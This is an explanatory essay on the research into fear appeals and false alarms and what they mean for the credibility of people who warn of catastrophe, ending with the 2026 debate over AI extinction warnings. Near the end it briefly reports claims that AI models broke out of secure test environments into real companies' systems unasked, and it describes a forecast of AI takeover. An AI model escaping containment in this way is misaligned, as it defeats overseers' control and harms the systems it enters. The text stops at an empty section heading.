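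*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) used far less restrictive inclusion criteria and covered 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The average person who received the more frightening message therefore scored higher on these outcomes than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations when the message contained efficacy information and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

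Health organisations also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American anti-drug group, considers them ineffective.

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. They all suggest that efficacy information makes fear appeals work better, but they differ on what happens without it.

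| Meta-analysis | Experiments included | Outcomes | Fear appeals with little or no efficacy information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Fear appeals of different strengths | Persuasion and defensive responses | Strong appeals produced the most defensive responses |
| Peters and colleagues | Six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently | Behaviour only | No effect of threat |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples that compared more and less frightening messages | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | Small positive effect (0.21) |

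One reason for the difference is that a message without efficacy information does not always leave people feeling helpless. Smokers who see a frightening advertisement with no advice still know that they could quit, and many know where to get help. The figure of 0.21 therefore shows that a warning can persuade people without stating a remedy, but not that it can persuade people who think no remedy exists. The model predicts that those people will reject the warning.

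Tannenbaum and colleagues also averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a message could count as a success if it changed people's minds but not their habits. When they looked at each outcome separately, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger improved attitudes and intentions, but the effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They left out defensive responses, so a smoker who decided to quit but resented the campaign for manipulating him would have counted as a success.

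Peters and colleagues' stricter rules produced a fairer test of the model but left only six studies, which could easily miss an effect as small as 0.21. Individual experiments also give very different results, as two from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list show. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, a fear appeal had no effect with low efficacy (−0.01) and a large one with high efficacy (0.81). In Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on encouraging women to exercise, the fear appeal had its largest effect (1.42) with no efficacy information, though each comparison involved only 40 women.

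Leaving out the remedy therefore usually seems to weaken a warning, and warnings backfire less often than the guides imply. Making a message more frightening may not help much either. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the more frightening message did no better on average (−0.05), although the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. On this evidence, a speaker has little reason to expect an apocalyptic warning to persuade more people than a serious one.

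### Which kind of efficacy information helps

Efficacy information can be about whether an action works (response efficacy) or whether people are capable of taking it (self-efficacy). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. It started from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of studies, so its results are not an independent check on the average effect of fear appeals.

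Fear appeals changed intentions and behaviour by 0.35 standard deviations when they included information that the recommended action worked, and by 0.18 when they did not. Information about people's ability to act made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.29 when it was included and 0.31 when it was not.

The finding about ability is weaker, because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied information about people's ability separately from information about whether the action worked. Bigsby and Albarracín also analysed 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within the same experiment. Frightening messages did much better with encouraging efficacy information than with discouraging information or none. The advantage was 0.73 when the encouragement covered only the remedy and 0.81 when it also covered people's ability, a difference that could easily be due to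 chance.

Some of the messages deliberately cast doubt on the remedy. One warned that people could catch HIV even while using a condom. Across 17 comparisons, frightening messages of this kind still had a positive average effect of 0.23, although they should have backfired if helplessness reliably turned fear into rejection. The number of studies is small, and readers may have kept believing that condoms work. Researchers rarely run such experiments, partly because many consider it unethical to make people feel less able to protect themselves.

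### Dangers that no individual can avert

Most of these findings come from studies of dangers that people can reduce on their own. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, 80% of the messages concerned health. Attending breast screening improves a woman's own chances whatever anyone else does, but writing to her representative about nuclear weapons hardly changes her risk.

The few results on environmental dangers suggest that the health findings may not apply well to them. Bigsby and Albarracín put the effect of fear appeals at 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, based on 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated a larger effect for environmental and social topics, 0.24 from 13 samples, perhaps because they also counted changes in attitudes. Warnings about shared dangers may change attitudes more than behavior, which would also fit the results of the climate experiments.

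Political action also tends to require more persistence than many health measures. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice as much effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended an ongoing one, such as exercising (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). Some political acts, such as signing a petition, take only a minute, but campaigns for new laws often take years.

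Defensive rejection is also harder to identify when the danger is shared. Witte suggested that people who live next to a nuclear reactor might cope with their fear by denying the risk, ignoring the reactor or protesting angrily. But the neighbours cannot make the reactor safe themselves, so protesting may be their best way to reduce the danger, and a researcher who counted it as defensive would be treating political action as a failure to deal with the danger.

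*The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) adapts the idea of efficacy to politics by distinguishing three beliefs. Internal efficacy is people's confidence that they understand an issue and can take political action on it. External efficacy is the belief that the government responds to people like them, and response efficacy is the belief that the proposed policy would work. A former lobbyist might know how to campaign for a carbon tax and be sure that it would reduce emissions, yet doubt that politicians would listen.

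To see whether news stories could change these beliefs, Hart and Feldman assigned 1,426 Americans to read one of six stories or nothing. Each story described the likely effects of climate change in the United States, such as heat waves and floods, and was either encouraging or discouraging about one of the three beliefs. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about each belief and said how likely they were to take political action in the next year, such as contacting an official or joining a protest.

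Doubts about government were the greatest obstacle. On average, people who read none of the stories rated their own political ability at 4.51 out of 7 and the remedy at 4.74, but the government's responsiveness at only 3.35. Only two of the stories clearly changed the belief they addressed. Reading that many people are able to take political action raised readers' rating of their own ability to 4.87, and reading that the government was not responding to public demands lowered their rating of its responsiveness to 3.02. Reading that the government did respond made no difference.

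People who held any of the three beliefs more strongly were more willing to act. Each extra point on one belief was associated with 0.28 to 0.37 points more willingness on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the other two beliefs and for factors such as political views. These are only associations, and already wanting to take part in politics may make people more confident.

The discouraging stories do not seem to have backfired. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that people who read them were, if anything, slightly more willing to act than people who read nothing, although the differences are small and uncertain. The experiment cannot show how the description of the danger alone affected readers, because every group that read about the effects of climate change also read efficacy information.

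Efficacy information may have a drawback. In an earlier experiment, Hart and Feldman found that encouraging information generally made people more hopeful and less afraid. Since both hope and fear were associated with a greater willingness to take political action, the drop in fear offset some of the benefit of the added hope.

News coverage often leaves out political action. In an earlier study, Hart and Feldman examined US network television reports about climate change between 2005 and 2011. About a third discussed whether action would work, but few discussed whether ordinary people could take part or whether the government would listen. Hart and Feldman think journalists could encourage more people to take part by describing specific steps.

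A speaker who proposes a political remedy also takes a side, because many people object to measures like carbon taxes, while few object to sunscreen. Half of the stories in Hart and Feldman's experiment described a carbon tax and half described investment in renewable energy. Participants who read about the tax rated laws to reduce dependence on fossil fuels as 0.22 points less effective than those who read about the investment did. Kotcher's experiment suggested that naming an unpopular remedy can also somewhat reduce trust in the speaker. But a speaker who leaves the remedy out may be criticized for describing a danger without offering a solution, as happened with a 2026 warning on AI.

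### Do frightened people turn against the speaker?

The large meta-analyses cannot answer this question because neither team recorded what people thought of the speaker. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes towards the danger or the recommended action, intentions and behaviour, while Bigsby and Albarracín used only intentions and behaviour. Researchers who do consider credibility sometimes treat it as a cause of persuasion instead of a result. In an experiment by Umeh, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, a fear appeal had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 when it came from a less credible one. With 134 women in each comparison, that difference could be due to chance, and it does not show how the warning affected the source's credibility.

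In the small experiment with the invented interview, fearful language did not damage the climate scientist's credibility when it came with a concrete recommendation. This fits the idea that offering a remedy protects the speaker's credibility, but so small a study could have missed a modest loss.

Message derogation is the closest thing to a regular measure of distrust in this research. The evidence that fear causes defensive reactions is mixed. Roberto and colleagues cite Lucy Popova's review of 29 studies of Witte's model, only seven of which tested this claim. Two supported it, three gave mixed results and two contradicted it.

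Roberto and colleagues' own study used survey data from 164 students at an American university, collected in early April 2020, soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The students said how much online information about the coronavirus frightened them and how far they agreed with statements about it, such as that it was exaggerated. Their average agreement was 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many were at least somewhat suspicious.

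More frightened students were no more likely to disparage the information, and they were slightly less likely to avoid it. Students who thought social distancing was effective and manageable disparaged the information less. These results support the advice to provide a remedy but not Witte's explanation of why it helps, since fear did not seem to drive the criticism. However, Roberto and colleagues examined fear and efficacy separately, while Witte's model predicts rejection mainly when high threat and low efficacy occur together. They also point out that warnings about the virus were everywhere at the time, which may have made them unusually hard to dismiss.

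The questions were about online information in general, so they measured the credibility of messages from many sources, not trust in a particular person. The students also answered the questions about efficacy and exaggeration in the same survey, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A student who already distrusted health officials might have doubted both that the virus was dangerous and that staying away from other people would help.

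## Predictions of catastrophe that do not come true

A speaker who predicts a catastrophe by a certain date may seem alarmist only after the date passes and nothing has happened. Experiments that measure reactions minutes after people read a message cannot detect this. The best evidence comes from weather warnings. Researchers in that field use the term "false-alarm effect" for a fall in trust or response after warnings of events that did not happen. The effect seems real but is usually modest, and several studies have failed to find it.

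### Forecasts of climate apocalypse

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) argue in *Apocalypse now?* that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, because nobody would survive if it came true. Unlike weather forecasters, who build up a record of successes and mistakes, people who forecast the apocalypse can therefore build up only a record of mistakes.

*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, examined 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, the earliest from 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 (61%) had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The average time until the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years in later ones.

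Strictly, the argument applies only to human extinction. Prince Charles, one of the forecasters in the collection, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and set a new date when an old one passed. Many people could live through such a collapse and remember who had predicted it. A warning like his is also conditional, and the harm may come after the deadline for action, so an expired deadline does not always prove the forecaster wrong, although many listeners will probably think it does.

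Rode and Fischbeck found many failed forecasts, but they did not measure whether people noticed the failures or lost trust because of them. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that did not mention uncertainty tended to have more search results online. The public may therefore mostly encounter the overconfident forecasts, and blame climate science in general when they fail.

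### How much trust a failed warning costs

In the earlier example, a listener was 70% sure that a speaker was careful rather than an alarmist who always warns. A single warning about a danger she thought 5% likely cut her trust to about 25%. If the danger then fails to appear, her trust falls further, to about 19%. When there is no danger, careful speakers still warn 10% of the time and alarmists always do, so her trust becomes 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3).

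That formula does not include the listener's initial belief in the danger. Someone who thought the danger 80% likely would have about 63% trust in the speaker after the warning, and would also end up at 19% when nothing happened. Most of this believer's loss of trust comes when nothing happens, whereas most of the sceptic's came when she heard the warning. If a careful speaker's mistakes are independent of one another, a second warning followed by no event would reduce trust to about 2%.

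If the danger had been real, trust would have ended at about 68%, slightly below the original 70%, because an alarmist would certainly have given the warning, while a careful speaker might have missed the danger. If the predicted catastrophe is extinction, the speaker's reputation cannot recover in this way because nobody would survive to see that the warning was right.

The loss of trust also depends on how many mistakes the listener expects from a careful speaker. If she knows that the danger is hard to detect, and that even careful speakers warn in half of the cases where it is absent, her trust falls to about 54% instead of 19% when nothing happens. Audiences who understand why a forecaster raised a false alarm can reasonably forgive it.

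### Experiments with false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it and later threatened them again. They tended to show less fear the second time. Breznitz took this as a sign that the warning had lost credibility, but he mainly measured fear, which can also fade as people get used to a situation.

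In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) measured trust more directly. They asked students to run a simulated road-salting company. Before each of 60 simulated nights, most participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. For some groups, the computer advised salting more often, so it gave more false alarms but missed fewer freezes.

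The table uses results for the 354 participants in LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice did not influence what people did.

| Salting recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
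| 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was 0.43 points lower in the group with the most false alarms than in the group with the fewest, a little under half a standard deviation. But when LeClerc and Joslyn directly compared the 64% and 60% groups that saw only advice, they found no reliable difference in trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. People stopped following the computer that missed 11 of the 18 freezes, although they trusted its forecasts as much as any other group trusted theirs. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

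A larger experiment also found a small effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in the UK to play ten rounds of a game in which they could spend points on protection from extreme weather. About 58% of one group's warnings were false, compared with about 25% for a group given more accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the last round, the first group offered an average of 305 points out of 500 for protection, and the second offered 330.

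That difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, and people in both groups still paid more when the forecast gave a higher probability of extreme weather. However, false alarms in the first three rounds reduced spending in the last round about as much as recent ones did. A speaker who raises a false alarm may therefore need more than a few years without another to regain trust.

### False alarms in real life

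About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so a strong false-alarm effect should be easy to find there, but studies have produced conflicting results.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, reported a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions about their trust in the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. Respondents who thought the agency made more errors trusted it less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. However, this was a single survey, and people who already distrust an agency may be quicker to remember its mistakes.

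For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that when a county's false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Residents' own sense of how often false alarms happened had no clear relationship to whether they took action.

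Those interviews covered only 17 weather events, so the comparison is between a small number of places, which may have differed in other ways. Trainor and colleagues urge caution. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used records from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when an area's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. These records cannot show whether the victims had stopped trusting the warnings.

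*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a tornado warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

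Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake alert system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. Most were still willing to follow alerts, although they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 people in Japan, found that residents who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Their perceptions of the false alarm rate were not significantly related to the actual rate.

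### Why people often forgive false alarms

Most people do not seem to keep an accurate count of false alarms. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official rate in most areas was above 50%. People in the surveys by Lim and colleagues guessed an average of 39%, but the rate in their counties averaged about 87%. Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may therefore affect how people remember a forecaster's record, just as their memory of the record may affect their trust.

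People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause. Some of the second group thought the forecaster had made a mistake, and others thought the forecaster had lied. When a predicted event doesn't happen, one person may therefore still trust the forecaster, while another doubts the forecaster's competence and a third doubts the forecaster's honesty.

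People may be more forgiving of a false alarm if they are told the reasons for the warning. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) reports that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response as long as they understand why the warning was given. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also advises agencies to be transparent, but adds that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms.

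False alarms caused by broken equipment may be harder to forgive. Nautilus reports that a siren in the town of Carnation has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said she no longer trusted it and would wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably unwise.

People who wrongly predict a global catastrophe could lose more trust than weather forecasters do after a false alarm. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and everyone can see the damage on the news. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while preventing a global catastrophe may require expensive changes that last for decades. But few people follow any one of these speakers closely enough to notice when a predicted date passes, unless critics remind them. No study seems to have measured trust in the same speaker before and after a predicted catastrophe did not happen.

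### The cost of saying nothing

Failing to warn of a disaster can also reduce trust. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the National Weather Service missed more tornadoes trusted it less, as did those who noticed more false alarms. In the British experiment, participants whose forecasts often failed to warn of extreme seasons ended up trusting the forecasts less than participants whose forecasts were accurate, but spent more on protection, whether or not a warning came.

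The public seems to blame officials more for failing to warn of a volcanic eruption than for taking precautions against one that doesn't happen. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, the failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 drew lasting criticism, but people later considered the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, even though the feared eruption did not follow.

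This asymmetry gives officials a reason to warn even when they are unsure. That reason is weaker for someone warning of extinction, because nobody would be left to criticise those who stayed silent.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning may also seem false because people acted on it. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated.

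Critics who thought the warnings about the Y2K bug were exaggerated had some evidence, since countries that appeared to have prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. But those countries benefited from software that suppliers had repaired elsewhere, and they could fix smaller faults as they appeared. Some remaining faults did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The bug was real, but the quiet New Year alone does not show how much damage it would have done without the repairs.

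Suppose the listener in the updating example is certain that the repairs would have averted the danger if it was real. She then learns nothing from an uneventful outcome, and her trust stays where it was after the warning. If she had thought the danger 50% likely, her trust stays at about 54% instead of falling to 19%. If she had thought it 5% likely, her trust is only about 25%. Speakers who help to prevent a disaster therefore get little credit from people who thought it unlikely.

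Engineers can test whether repairs prevented a disaster from the Y2K bug, or whether none was going to happen, by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and recording what breaks. Disputes about warnings of climate catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation are harder to settle because nobody can run such a test on a whole climate or civilisation.

### The revision of RCP8.5

Climate researchers have long used a scenario called RCP8.5 to study a future with very high greenhouse gas emissions. The number is the extra heating the scenario assumes by 2100, in watts per square metre. A scenario like this describes what would happen under certain assumptions, whether or not those assumptions are likely.

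In their paper on scenarios for the next generation of climate models, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible. They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policies and recent emissions trends. They also found that many older low-emission scenarios no longer matched what had happened, so they narrowed the range at both ends.

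Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policies, called the change a blow to trust in elite institutions. Its article, *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse*, linked the scenario to activists' predictions, including Roger Hallam's claim that children would die within 10 to 20 years. Van Vuuren and colleagues had not made those predictions, but readers could easily conclude that one group of experts had been wrong about everything.

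The article's stronger point is that some researchers and journalists presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which turned an extreme assumption into a forecast. People who heard it described that way have some reason to trust those speakers less. Other researchers had already objected to this description. Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, carried an earlier estimate that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, on a path closer to a lower scenario called RCP6.

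The revision also partly reflects prevention, since climate policies helped make the highest emissions implausible. Supporters and critics can therefore interpret it in opposite ways. No one seems to have published a survey testing whether the revision affected trust in climate scientists.

### AI forecasts with dates

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast that describes, often month by month, how AI systems could take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a somewhat better guess when the scenario came out, and by late 2025 he was saying around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

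The forecast has been revised, but as of December 2026 it has not yet failed, because the year in its title has not arrived. If 2027 ends without anything like the events it describes, that will count against the authors' judgement of timing, but it will be much weaker evidence about whether the systems it describes would be dangerous once someone built them. A listener who remembers only the title may not make that distinction.

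Whether a revision should lower trust depends on how the forecaster makes it. Prince Charles gave new dates after the old ones had passed, whereas Kokotajlo changed his estimate in advance and said that progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario described. A careful forecaster should revise a date when the evidence changes, and should be as willing to move it earlier as later. If the date only moves later, listeners have good reason to suspect that no evidence would make the speaker give up the warning.

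### Warnings of unlikely events

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance expects it not to happen. If it does not happen, the warning has not failed, and that single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was the right number.

Suppose a listener is again 70% sure that a speaker is careful. When careful speakers warn of a 10% chance of an event, it happens 10% of the time, but when exaggerators give the same warning, it happens only 1% of the time. If nothing happens, the listener's trust falls to about 68%, compared with 19% in the example where the speaker gave no probability. After ten separate warnings and no events, it would be about 47%. An honest speaker who gives a low probability therefore loses little trust when the event doesn't happen once, but a long series of such warnings without an event should eventually make listeners suspicious.

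This protection works only if the audience hears and remembers the probability. The study of eruption forecasts reports that people become least willing to respond when they treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk. Yet Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mention uncertainty tend to be less visible online, so a speaker who gives a 10% chance that the world will end may still become known for predicting that it would.

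## Warnings from people who may gain by them

Listeners who suspect a speaker's motives have a reason to doubt him as soon as he speaks, without waiting for a prediction to fail. If he would profit from a warning whether or not the danger is real, the warning is poor evidence of the danger. In September 2026, employees of the AI company Anthropic said that AI could kill everyone while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people suspected that they stood to profit from the warnings. The suspicion fits some of those employees much better than others. Polls taken around that time show widespread fear of AI but reveal little about whether people trusted the speakers.

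### Speaking against one's own interest

In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some students believed the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others believed he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. The speech seemed less biased and was more persuasive when it went against what students would expect from the candidate's background or audience.

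Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener might suspect. The first is knowledge bias, where the speaker is sincere but knows only one side of a dispute, as a lifelong environmentalist might. This suspicion leads the listener to doubt the speaker's judgement. The second is reporting bias, where the speaker knows better but tells the audience what it wants to hear, as a candidate might in front of a friendly crowd. A listener who suspects this doubts the speaker's honesty.

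Speakers can also answer doubts about their honesty through their actions. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich considered how people can avoid learning false beliefs from others who do not hold them. Someone who says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe becomes more convincing after eating one. A sincere speaker gives up little by eating it, but a liar would probably refuse. An act that makes a claim more believable in this way is called a costly signal. Henrich was mainly explaining how religions spread, for example through fasting and martyrdom.

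A costly signal is evidence that a speaker is sincere, but only indirect evidence that they are right. Someone can sincerely believe a mushroom is safe, eat it, and be poisoned. In the earlier updating example, a single warning lowered a listener's confidence that the speaker was careful from 70% to about 25%, and raised her belief in the danger from 5% to about 12%.

Suppose she had divided the other 30% equally between two kinds of alarmist who always warn, profiteers and sincere believers. The speaker then makes a sacrifice that no profiteer would make, but that a careful speaker and a sincere believer are equally likely to make. She can now rule out the profiteers. A careful speaker had a 14% chance of giving the warning, so her trust that he is careful becomes 0.7 × 0.14 / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.15), or about 40%, and her belief in the danger rises to about 16%. She still thinks he is probably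 an alarmist, though a sincere one.

### Where the word "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that makes a technology seem more powerful by exaggerating its dangers. He complained that many academics, journalists and filmmakers accepted companies' boasts about their technology and turned them into warnings. A critic who says that social media companies can control people's minds, for example, makes their advertising sound more effective than it may be.

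Vinsel was mostly writing about outsiders, who could be entirely sincere and might repeat a company's boasts only because they were gullible. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to people inside the industry who exaggerate the dangers of their own products to promote them. This accusation is more serious, because an insider who invents a danger to raise the value of his shares is dishonest.

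In either sense, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates. A warning that AI might kill everyone suggests that AI is powerful, but any accurate warning about a powerful technology would suggest the same about that technology. People who call a warning criti-hype therefore need an independent reason to think the danger is smaller than the speaker says.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's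 staff understood the risks but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. Nolan reports that two Anthropic employees publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right about what the builders believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

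Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building. He also cited recent cases in which AI models had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed, but weaker evidence that the colleagues were right. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years.

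Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon, his former employee, much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026). Coxon's thread had 169 million views, according to the same post. Amodei then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

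Coxon's opinions were not new. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more willing to listen. He also describes how repetition can make a belief seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. The view counts therefore do not show that people found Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma.

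### Marketing, vagueness and hidden loyalties

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a serious public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, is the most suspicious of the critics. He argues that technology executives have a long record of false predictions, that journalists repeated the new ones without asking for evidence, and that the public can no longer tell whether a warning reflects a real catastrophe or an approaching share sale. He also suspects that companies call for regulation because it would burden their rivals. But he also worries that rogue AI systems could build biological weapons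 or attack critical infrastructure, and that exaggerated claims will make people take those risks less seriously.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real. He argues that investors who have put huge sums into AI need to believe it is extraordinarily powerful, and that talk of extinction helps persuade them, whether or not anyone intends it to.

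The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that AI companies have spread a myth of brilliant men creating machines beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves. He objects to journalists assuming that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. Ball is less interested in the share sale than Jones is. In the terms of the 1978 experiment, he suspects the industry of knowledge bias rather than the reporting bias Jones suspects.

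Other critics complained that Coxon had given people too little evidence and guidance. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the AI reporter Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring warning signs and no proposed law. A friend had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, but Coxon's posts contained no answer because he was appealing mainly to other researchers at AI companies. Critics often fault frightening messages for offering no remedy, but Forlini also doubted the warning because it came without proof. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz likewise said that Coxon was spreading fear without showing specific negligence that anyone could correct.

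In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. His account contained little of the secret wrongdoing that a whistleblower might expose.

A few critics questioned whether Coxon was who he appeared to be. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon was a long-standing "doomer", a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely. Goertzel said Coxon had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, before he worked on AI. He cited a fellowship in 2021 and a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement, though he admitted that the exact amount of the scholarship was online gossip. He also thought that Coxon and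 his allies had timed the resignation for maximum effect.

Goertzel nevertheless wrote that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and that his technical skills were real. Goertzel's evidence of planning is mostly circumstantial, and effective altruists commonly encourage people worried about AI to work at AI companies. But if Coxon expected catastrophe before he joined, his time inside the companies is weaker evidence than it would be if he had changed his mind there.

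Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level general intelligence, so listeners could discount his criticism because he has interests of his own. They would do better to check his factual claims about Coxon's past.

### The equity that Coxon left behind

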